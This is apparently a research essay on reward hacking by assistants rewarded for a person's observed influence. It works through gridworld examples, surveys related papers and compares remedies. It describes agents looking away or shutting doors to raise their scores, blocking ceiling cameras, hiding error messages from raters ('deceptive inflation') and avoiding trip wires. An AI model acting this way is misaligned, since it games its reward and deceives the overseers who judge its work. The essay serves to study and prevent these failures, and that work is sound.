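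The experimenters deliberately withheld the programming problem from the language model that estimates these probabilities, giving it only the program so far. The person is therefore responding to information the estimator lacks, as in the lamp example, where a robot looks away until somebody has pointed at the lit one. Suppose the problem says to print "NO" if there is no solution. The next line may be obvious to someone who has read the problem, but it is hard to predict from the program alone, so it counts as influence. Withholding the problem is probably useful here, because it makes the assistant stop earlier and hand control back.

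But the assistant can't exploit that ignorance. The experimenters chose all the training examples before training began, drawing on another language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming-contest questions, one for each question. The assistant only learned to imitate the selected stretches. It didn't collect a reward while working with anyone, and it couldn't control what the estimator saw.

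A coding assistant could raise its reward by leaving the specification unread if designers rewarded it, while it worked, for the programmer's estimated influence, and if the estimate used only the files the assistant had opened. The programmer's next lines would then look like free choices, even where the specification dictated them. The experimenters expect their approach to extend to assistants that act more independently, but they haven't built one with this kind of reward.

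Empower did well at its own task. A language model played the programmer on 554 problems and solved more with Empower than with any alternative assistant. With one small model, Empower's success rate was more than double that of the strongest alternative. Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use Empower. The participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

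Empower also made 38% fewer suggestions, and these were about half as long. The user study therefore can't separate the benefit of stopping at the right moment from that of interrupting less. The simulated experiments are more informative on this question because they included assistants trained to stop after a fixed number of tokens. Neither the user study nor the simulated experiments measured whether people had more influence over the finished program.

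The related paper *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much influence an agent has through its own actions. Its main experiments assume that the agent sees the full state, but an appendix gives a version of the measure for partial observability. That version is the formula for observed influence, with the agent in place of the person.

An agent can't respond to something it doesn't know, so a formula that accounts for everything the agent remembers won't count its ignorance as influence. But a person often responds to things that an assistant hasn't seen, so a formula that is fairly safe for measuring an agent's own influence may be unsafe when an assistant uses it to measure a person's.

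### Helping one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to people whose influence isn't part of the assistant's reward. They put three agents on a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which moves once they reach it. The assistant can move boxes and earns reward only for the user's empowerment. It sees the grid but not the goals.

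To calculate the reward, a simulator tries each of the user's possible first moves, then has everyone move at random until three steps have passed, and records where the user ends up. The reward is the mutual information between the first move and the final position. The calculation treats all first moves as equally likely, whatever the user's habits, so the assistant couldn't gain by making the user harder to predict. It also couldn't gain by looking away, because the simulator starts from the true state.

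After training, Yang and colleagues measured the *bystander's* empowerment and compared it with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They did this for four kinds of assistant, in 100 random layouts each, and repeated it with assistants that inferred the user's goal instead. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant can do | Reward for user's empowerment | Goal inference |
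| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| The same, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The often-quoted top figure of 96% comes from assistants that used goal inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so assistants trained with it would not have this reason to freeze the bystander.

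The rates measure how often the bystander lost influence, but not how much. They also depend on what the trained assistants are compared with. An assistant acting at random presumably freezes the bystander now and then, so the trained assistants in the last row had a lower standard to meet. The program that generated the layouts boxed the user in but kept most other boxes out of the bystander's way, so the bystander often had more influence to lose than the user. A different set of rooms could give quite different percentages.

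One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them back, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another could have moved a single box to free a bystander trapped in a corner, but it left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that spot.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens, which mostly consists of adding up the bystander's gains and losses. Suppose the trained assistant makes five more moves than the random one does that help the user and each take at least 0.4 bits from the bystander. These extra moves take at least 2 bits in total, so the bystander ends up worse off unless everything else the assistant does gives back 2 bits or more.

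In a smaller experiment, the researchers rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. The new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the user reached fewer goals.

These assistants did harm without restricting what they saw. They gave up the bystander's influence because they weren't rewarded for it. The assistant with the fixed camera has the same reason to keep the door to the second room shut. The experiment makes that example more believable, since trained agents did trade away influence that their reward left out. However, the designers decided what to leave out, so the experiment can't show whether an assistant would learn to cause such an omission itself.

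### Counting goals instead of bits

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure influence differently. They start from a list of goals that a person *might* have. The robot never tries to guess the actual one. For each goal g, it uses a model of the world to work out V(g), the probability that the person would reach that goal if they pursued it. The person's power is then

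log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable outcomes over uncertain ones. If someone can reach any of eight goals for certain, their power is 3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles confusion better than effective empowerment does. In the example of the light and fan switches, peeling off the labels raised effective empowerment, but it lowers their measure. With ζ = 2, the measure is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit with the labels on. Without them, the person gets what they want half the time, and the measure falls to log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit.

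The robot's model of the person allows for mistakes, so more options aren't always better. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot free to offer any number of options will offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person picks the right one. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. Beyond that, the person's mistakes outweigh the added choice.

They intend the approach for worlds that the robot sees fully or only in part, and give the equations for partly visible worlds in a supplement. Their one learning experiment used a small grid that the robot could see in full. A human stood behind a locked door, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is a good result for a robot that was told nothing about the human's actual goal. However, the experiment could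 not test reward hacking by choosing what to observe, because the robot had no camera to point and no way to hide part of the grid.

A partial view could change this measure even when what the person can do stays the same. In the lamp example, suppose the two possible goals are that the left lamp is lit and that the right lamp is lit, and the person can't affect either. A robot that sees which lamp is lit gives one goal a probability of 1 and the other 0, so the person's power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a robot that hasn't looked simply averaged over what it doesn't know, it would give each goal a probability of ½, and the power would be −1 bit. Looking would then raise the robot's score by a bit without helping anybody. The robot would have a reason to look at the lamps, whereas observed influence gives it a reason to look away, but its score would still depend on what it had seen.

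Heitzig and Potham are more concerned about the world model. They warn that faulty training could make it "convenient" but inaccurate and lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. For instance, if the model overestimates how reliably someone picks the right option, it will also overestimate their power. A robot that avoided situations in which the person made mistakes might never correct this overestimate. This would be gaming the measure by choosing what to observe, but nobody seems to have tested for it.

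*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a similar measure, starting with the person's ability to reach each goal and building up to the long-term power of everyone involved. It assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, compared a goal-based measure of this kind with empowerment in randomly generated worlds. The two tended to rise and fall together, but the measures they compared agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Good results with one measure are therefore weak evidence of what an assistant would do with the other. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also mention a companion manuscript on how the choice of which goals count can be gamed under an objective based on reaching goals.

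## Ways to prevent it, and what each leaves open

An assistant rewarded for the human influence it observes may watch a person at a cabinet instead of fetching a trolley to move the crate in the way. It may also shut a door to keep the person in front of its fixed camera, or look away from two lamps until the person has pointed at the lit one.

The assistant's measure misses some of the person's influence in the crate and door examples, and counts influence the person doesn't have in the lamp example. A remedy that only raises or only lowers the score will therefore help in some cases and do harm in others.

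Nobody seems to have tried a remedy on an assistant that both is rewarded for a person's influence and chooses what it observes. Designers have tried some remedies in related settings, and researchers have proposed others. The verdicts on the three examples come from arithmetic, not experiments.

### Measuring influence outside the assistant's view

The most direct remedy is to train the assistant in a simulator and compute its reward from the simulator's full state, while the assistant acts on what its camera shows. It then earns 26 bits for moving the crate versus 20 for watching, 4 for opening the door versus 2 for keeping it shut, and nothing from the lamps. ESR would need only a modest change, giving the full state to the networks that estimate influence and the camera image to the network that chooses actions. Designers of robots that direct their own sensors already use a similar method,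 scoring each robot against information it can't see.

The assistant needs the reward only during training, so it can work outside the simulator afterward. But it can't keep learning in the person's home, where nobody has the full state. It will also keep any bad behavior it learned from errors in the simulation. For example, if the simulated people never use the hallway, the assistant has no reason to keep it clear.

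In a real home, the nearest substitute is a set of sensors that the assistant can't move, such as ceiling cameras. A camera above the cabinet keeps recording while the assistant fetches the trolley, so moving the crate scores higher again, 26 to 20. The score for opening the door depends on where the cameras are. It is 4 bits with a camera in each room, but still 1.31 with one in the first room only. A camera that always has the lamps in view records no influence from the pointing.

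The assistant can't turn these cameras, but it may be able to stand in front of one. If it blocks the camera over the lamps until the person has pointed and then steps aside, the reward calculation has the same gap as before and records the same false bit. Everitt and colleagues point out this drawback of separate reward sensors. The assistant finds its way with its own camera, so it loses nothing by blocking the one on the ceiling.

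The designer can also keep the assistant's own sensors and compute the reward from its beliefs, by averaging the person's influence over the states the assistant considers possible. This removes the reward for looking away from the lamps and fixes the other two cases. When the assistant walks away from the cabinet, it still believes the person is opening drawers, so it credits them with 2 bits per step. It also opens the door, because it expects the person to use the places it can't see.

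To do this at deployment, the assistant needs sensible beliefs about the state, a model of how actions change the world, and a model of what the person would do in each state. The model of the person is probably the hardest to get. ESR learns a person's habits from records that pair their actions with the full state, but an assistant with a partial view can only pair their actions with what it saw, and it has no records from rooms it never enters.

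*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) computes the empowerment of an agent that can't directly observe the state of its food. For every combination of the agent's state and its belief about the food, the method lists all possible sequences of n actions and predicts what the agent would observe after each one. With four actions and five steps, that would be 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences per combination, and the method can't reuse results from neighbouring combinations. It also predicts observations from a single blended belief. This is reasonable for an agent's own actions, but an assistant that applied it to the person who points at lamps would still record the false bit.

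### How an assistant could exploit a wrong belief

Suppose there is a cabinet in a workshop that the assistant has never visited. A person there has 3 bits of influence if the cabinet works and none if it doesn't. The assistant's model assigns a 90% chance that it works, but only half of such cabinets do. If the assistant sends the person there and doesn't look, it credits them with 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits. If it looks, it finds out whether the cabinet works and credits them with 1.5 bits on average. If the person would have had 2 bits in the kitchen, sending them to the workshop without looking makes them worse off on average but raises the assistant's score.

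An assistant that plans with this model has no reason to avoid looking, because it expects to credit 2.7 bits either way. But an assistant that learns by trial and error, as ESR's does, would receive 1.2 bits more reward when it doesn't look. It could therefore learn to stay out of the workshop, where it would have discovered the mistake. A designer could reduce the risk by training the belief model only to make accurate predictions, using visits that follow a fixed schedule rather than the assistant's choices.

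There is some evidence that learned beliefs can stay appropriately vague. In an experiment in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025), agents look for treasure in one of three possible locations and can query an oracle that reveals the right one. Before the query, their belief states varied widely and didn't favour any location. Afterwards, they fell into three clear groups, one for each location. However, this evidence comes from a plot of belief states, which doesn't test whether the agents' probabilities were accurate. The agents also couldn't gain reward by believing something false.

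*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* replaces mutual information with a count of the goals a person could attain, calculated from a world model and a model of human behaviour. If opening each drawer is a possible goal, the person's power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits with the crate in place and log₂ 8 = 3 bits without it, the same figures as for effective empowerment. So for the crate, the improvement comes entirely from using a model instead of the assistant's view, and a wrong model would cause the same trouble as a wrong belief.

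### Changing what the assistant controls or gains

Fixing the camera in place helps only if the designer attaches it to the room. A camera on the assistant's chest still loses sight of the cabinet when the assistant goes for the trolley. A camera on the wall opposite the cabinet keeps it in view, and one that always faces the lamps removes the false bit. But the assistant had a reason to shut the door because the camera was fixed, and a movable camera would give it a reason to open the door.

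A designer could instead require the assistant to look round the whole home regularly. If that takes two steps in every ten, watching scores 8 × 2 = 16 bits and moving the crate scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the assistant prefers watching even more strongly than before. The result is better if the round takes four steps and passes the trolley, because the assistant can bring the trolley back on the way. Watching then scores 6 × 2 = 12 bits and moving the crate scores 6 × 3 = 18, so the assistant prefers to move the crate.

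In the door example, the wording of the inspection rule matters, because if the assistant only has to inspect rooms it can enter, it can shut a door to have fewer rooms to inspect. In the lamp example, regular inspection limits the false influence to whatever has changed since the last inspection.

Rewarding the assistant for gaining information wouldn't stop it looking away from the lamps. *RLAF* (2025), which trains agents on multi-step tasks, describes a scoring method of this kind that favours behaviour that improves the agent's beliefs about subgoals it can't observe. In the lamp example, a robot that looks at the lamps first gains one bit of information, but a robot that looks away gains the same bit from the person's pointing. Both earn the same information bonus, and the robot that looked away still scores higher because it also records a bit of influence.

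Penalizing the assistant for being uncertain when the person acts would work better. False influence can't exceed how much the person responds to things the assistant doesn't know, which in turn can't exceed the assistant's uncertainty about the state. If the designer subtracts that uncertainty from observed influence, the result can't exceed true influence. The robot that looks away from the lamps then scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that looks, so a slightly larger penalty would make it prefer to look.

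However, this charge makes the problem with the door worse. With the door open and the camera fixed, the assistant has an average of 2.69 bits of uncertainty about where the cup is. Its score for opening the door falls from 1.31 to −1.38, compared with 2 for keeping it shut. The charge doesn't affect the crate, since all the drawers have sprung shut by the time the person acts again. In a real home, the charge would also encourage the assistant to investigate many things that make no difference to anyone.

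Lengthening the horizon helps only with the crate. At a discount factor of 0.9, watching narrowly earns more than moving the crate, but at 0.95 moving the crate earns about 22% more over an unlimited future, if nobody puts it back. The door and the lamps offer their extra reward at every step or every time the person points, so a longer horizon doesn't make them less attractive. It also makes it worthwhile to set up other hacks over several steps, which MONA's short horizon is meant to prevent.

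### Paying the assistant to watch the person

A designer who worries that the assistant will look away might add a bonus for keeping the person's surroundings in view. Suppose the bonus is b bits per step. Over ten steps, the totals for the crate are then

watching: 10 × (2 + b) = 20 + 10b

moving the crate: 6 × (3 + b) = 18 + 6b

The bonus widens the gap from 2 bits to 2 + 4b and moves the tie between the two options from 12 steps to 12 + 4b. At b = 1, the assistant needs more than 16 steps for helping to be the better option, and its discount factor has to exceed about 0.93 instead of 0.904.

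With the door open, the person is out of the fixed camera's view three-quarters of the time, so the assistant loses three-quarters of the bonus, which gives it another reason to keep the door shut. With the lamps, the bonus does nothing if the robot can watch the person without seeing what they are pointing at. If the bonus requires it to see the lamps as well, looking away for one step loses b and gains one bit, so b has to be more than 1 to deter this.

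Attention can still be worth rewarding. The designer may want a responsive assistant, as Salge and Polani did when they proposed human-to-robot transfer empowerment. The person may be at risk of falling, or the assistant may need to learn their habits before it can form good beliefs about what they do elsewhere. Rewarding an occasional glance is safer than rewarding every step of watching. If the assistant can earn the bonus at most once every ten steps, it earns the same bonus whether it stays at the cabinet or fetches the trolley, so the bonus doesn't change the comparison of 20 with 18.

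### The proposals in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei and colleagues list ten preliminary approaches to reward hacking, several of which could apply here.

One way to prevent it is to combine *multiple rewards*, for instance by taking their average or their minimum. Suppose a designer combines the assistant's own measure of influence with one from ceiling cameras that see everything relevant. Taking the minimum fixes the lamp case, because the ceiling cameras record zero. But it doesn't change the scores for the crate or the door, where the assistant's own measure is already lower. The average fixes both, giving 22 bits for moving the crate against 20 for watching, and 2.66 for opening the door against 2 for keeping it shut. But in the lamp case, it still gives half a bit for looking away. Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards together, as it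 would if the assistant could block every camera at once.

Another proposal is to make the reward function an agent that explores the environment and looks for situations that the AI system rates as high in reward but a person rates as low. A second robot in this role might notice that the pointing has no effect on the lamps. With the crate and the door, however, the assistant's mistake is to give *low* scores to situations that are good for the person, so the second robot would have to look for those as well. Amodei and colleagues add that the checking agent has to be more powerful than the agent it checks, in a sense they call subtle.

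*Model lookahead* bases the reward on the future states that an agent's plan is likely to produce, so a designer can penalise a plan to overwrite the reward function before the agent carries it out. In the crate and door cases, lookahead helps if the model predicts future states and the designer computes influence from them, which makes it a form of the belief-based remedy. If the model instead predicts the assistant's future views, the assistant will still plan to watch and to shut the door.

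With *variable indifference*, the agent optimises some parts of the world but not others. Here the designer would want the assistant to use its camera to find things out, but not to choose views for their effect on the score. One way might be to score the person's influence from what a camera on a fixed schedule would have recorded. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar approach to learning a reward function, in which the agent estimates what the function would have become if the agent had behaved safely. They note that this can take a lot of computation. Amodei and colleagues point out that the designer may target a partially observed version of a variable instead of the variable itself. For example, an assistant indifferent to where its camera points may still control its view by shutting a door.

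*Reward capping* limits how much the agent can earn. Amodei and colleagues say that it can't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, and it also fails here. With a cap of 2 bits per step, watching earns 20 but moving the crate earns only 12. With a cap of 18 on the total, the two options tie. Looking away from the lamps earns only one bit at a time, so a cap low enough to prevent it would also remove most of the reward for real help.

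*Trip wires* are weaknesses that a designer plants deliberately and monitors. A designer could set up a pair of lamps that nobody can affect, ask someone to point at the lit one, and shut the assistant down if it regularly looks away just before the person points. This would reveal the hack but wouldn't remove the incentive. Amodei and colleagues add that a capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere.

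Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a measurement that could help with monitoring. It uses two figures from records of people using a system: how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the possible goals a typical episode satisfies, whether or not anybody intended them. Suppose there are four possible goals, people achieve theirs 80% of the time, and an average episode satisfies 1.2 of them. A goal picked at random would then succeed 30% of the time. The formula compares the two rates:

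0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.7) = 0.77 bits

This measurement is a lower limit on how much the episodes reveal about what people were trying to do. It would fall to zero if people succeeded no more often than chance. It can be positive when they do worse than chance, so a monitor has to check the success rate too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend it for measurement, not as a training signal. The records would also have to come from a source other than the view the assistant chose.

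Amodei and colleagues also discuss, as a form of oversight, giving an agent its true reward on only a small share of episodes. A designer could put temporary cameras in a home for a random sample of days and use true influence as the reward on those days. If the assistant can't tell which days are checked, moving the crate has the higher expected reward once checked days make up more than 25% of the total. For the door, the threshold is about 26%. Looking away from the lamps still raises the reward on every unchecked day. Training only on the checked days would fix all three cases, but Amodei and colleagues expect this to make learning very slow.

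### Measuring influence through the person's own observations

The original definition of empowerment ends at the agent's own sensors. For a person, that suggests

I(person's action; what the person later observes | what the person knows now)

The person sees the drawers open while the assistant is fetching the trolley, and sees the cup in whichever room they put it, so the assistant should move the crate and open the door. The lamps also stop being a problem, because people can only respond to what they know. If the formula includes everything the person knows, their pointing reveals nothing more about which lamp is lit.

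The assistant has to know what the person sees and remembers to use this measure. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) develops a planning method for an agent whose reward depends on the beliefs of an observer who sees only part of the world. The agent tracks those beliefs, but it sees the complete state. A household assistant would have to estimate both the state of the home and how much of it the person has seen.

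The assistant could also raise its score by changing what the person sees. For example, it could show them the number of whichever drawer they just tried, even if the drawer is stuck. It might also steer people away from work whose results they never see, such as writing to a politician, and towards a panel of coloured lights.

### When an assistant gains by hiding things

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant would ever have reason to interfere with what a person sees. In their model, the assistant and the person share the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given the person strictly more information.

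One paper finds that even a perfectly helpful assistant sometimes has to interfere with what a person sees. In one example, a person looks at a list of software versions they could install. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system, but it can't send messages. It can only remove entries from the list, so it does best by removing the incompatible versions.

This incentive comes from the assistant's private information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best solution without interference if the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can communicate freely with the person. A person who knows that the assistant always removes incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. When Emmons and colleagues judge interference by what a person who knows the assistant's whole strategy can learn, instead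 of judging each action separately, they find that there is always a best solution without it.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers of the same type, and the assistant makes them look like different types. The person's choice then reveals which type they prefer, and the assistant can use that knowledge later. If the person and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions, there is always a best solution that doesn't need this trick.

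The remaining incentive comes from human error. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A person can learn which is better from a short summary, or also learn by how much from a long manual. In the model, people choose correctly more often when the difference is larger. With the summary, they expect the better option to be worth 4 and get 3.93 on average. With the manual, they make more mistakes when the better option is worth only 1, so they average 3.86. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual.

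Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation, with no human participants, of a person choosing among five products. The person and the assistant each saw different features of the products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only reduced the reward. The more private information it had, the more products it had to hide to maximize the reward. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, which in effect made the choice for them.

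These assistants interfere because it benefits the person, but a reward for influence can discourage such helpful interference. Suppose a person picks at random from six software versions, three of them compatible. Removing the incompatible ones raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, but lowers the person's influence over which version they install from log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The theorems also don't rule out harmful interference by an assistant rewarded for influence, because they assume that the assistant is trying to give the person what they want.

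### Asking people who see only part of the world

A designer could ask people how much influence they had and train the assistant on their answers, instead of calculating what they observe. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the case where human raters see only part of an AI system's behaviour. The system learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the raters, given what they believe about the parts they can't see.

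In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to install software, fails, and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees no error may assume the agent never tried. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide its errors. They call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent gets better ratings by making people overestimate it. In another example, the agent produces long logs, even though the rater dislikes them, because the rater might not otherwise believe it had done the work. They call this *overjustification*, in which the agent performs worse to stop people from underestimating it.

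They prove that at least one of these occurs when training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, provided that the truly best behaviour doesn't also look best and each state always produces the same observation. An assistant rewarded according to people's ratings of their own influence could fail in similar ways. It might open a drawer in front of the person while neglecting the boiler, or spend time showing the person the crate it moved instead of moving another one.

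A designer can try to correct for this by modelling what the raters saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small simulated cases in which ordinary training had failed. The correction produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

Different reward functions can explain the same ratings. Suppose a rater sees a successful installation but can't tell whether the agent had error-hiding switched on, and thinks both equally likely. If their ratings imply an average value of 4, the true values with error-hiding off and on could be 4 and 4, 8 and 0, or 0 and 8. A system that settles on 8 for hiding errors will learn to hide them, even with a perfect model of the rater.

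In other cases, the ratings do resolve the ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a rater is sure that a robot hand pressed three times in one type of situation, and values the whole sequence at zero. Each press in that situation must therefore be worth zero, which helps to determine the value of a press in another situation. Lang and colleagues also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

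### The remedies compared

In the table, "fixes" means that the assistant would no longer prefer the hack in that example. "Inference" means that the case for applying the remedy to this problem is based on the arithmetic above.

| Remedy | Crate | Door | Lamps | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full state in simulation | Fixes | Fixes | Fixes | Tried, but only where assistants couldn't choose their view |
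| Sensors fixed in the home | Fixes if they cover the cabinet | Fixes if they cover both rooms | Fixes unless the assistant can block them | Inference |
| Influence averaged over beliefs | Fixes if the models are accurate | Fixes if the models are accurate | Fixes | Proposed for rewards in general |
| Required coverage | Worse, unless the trolley is on the route | Depends on the rule | Limits the gain | Inference |
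| Bonus for gaining information | No help | No help | No help | Proposed for other tasks |
| Charge for uncertainty | No change | Worse | Fixes if the charge is high enough | Inference |
| Longer horizon | Fixes if the help lasts | No change | No change | Tried, but only in full view |
| Bonus for watching the person | Worse | Worse | Fixes only if large and tied to seeing the lamps | Inference |
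| Minimum of several measures | No change | No change | Fixes | Proposed for rewards in general |
| Average of several measures | Fixes | Fixes | Halves the gain | Proposed for rewards in general |
| Reward cap | Worse, or a tie | No help | No help | Proposed for rewards in general |
| True reward on random days | Fixes above 25% of days | Fixes above about 26% | Reduces the gain | Proposed for rewards in general |
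| Person's own observations | Fixes if the assistant can estimate them | Fixes if the assistant can estimate them | Fixes if it includes all the person knows | Inference from the original definition |

### An experiment to compare them

Amodei and colleagues called for environments in which agents can distort their own perception as a natural part of how the world works. A small gridworld with a movable camera would be one such environment. It could contain the cabinet and crate, the second room, and two lamps that sometimes change by themselves. The assistant could walk, push the crate, open and shut the door, and turn the camera, which would show only a few squares at a time. The simulated person would have fixed habits, so the experimenters could calculate the person's true influence exactly.

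The experimenters would train one assistant on true influence, one on observed influence, and one with each remedy. For each assistant, they would report observed influence, true influence, and how often the person achieved a goal the assistant didn't know about. The hack would show up as a rise in observed influence without a matching rise in true influence.

They would also need a baseline, such as the randomly acting assistant that Yang and colleagues used. A second baseline that stands still would be sensible, because a random assistant might sometimes shut the door by accident.

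Reporting the person's plain empowerment alongside their effective empowerment would help to distinguish confusing the person from giving them new options. If an assistant peels the labels off two switches, for example, effective empowerment rises but plain empowerment stays at 1 bit. Plain empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all mixes of actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* calculates it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the mix until the mutual information stops rising.

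The experimenters should calculate the best possible behaviour under each reward before training neural networks, as Farquhar and colleagues did for their camera task. This would separate the question of whether the hack earns the most reward from whether a learner finds it. For the crate, the best behaviour under observed influence should switch from watching to helping at a discount factor of about 0.904, or about 0.93 with an attention bonus of one bit per step.

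These thresholds apply to influence over the *next* state. Myers and colleagues use an objective that measures influence over the state a random number of steps ahead, by which time a drawer may have sprung shut and left no sign of the person's choice. The experimenters could therefore start with influence over the next state, then make the drawers stay open longer and switch to the full ESR objective.

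Two further comparisons would help identify the cause of any hack. In one, an assistant would have the same narrow view but couldn't turn its camera, which would show how much of the problem comes from controlling the camera and how much from seeing only part of the world. The other would vary the assistant's memory and how often the lamps change, to test whether looking away increases reward only when the assistant can't already tell which lamp is lit.
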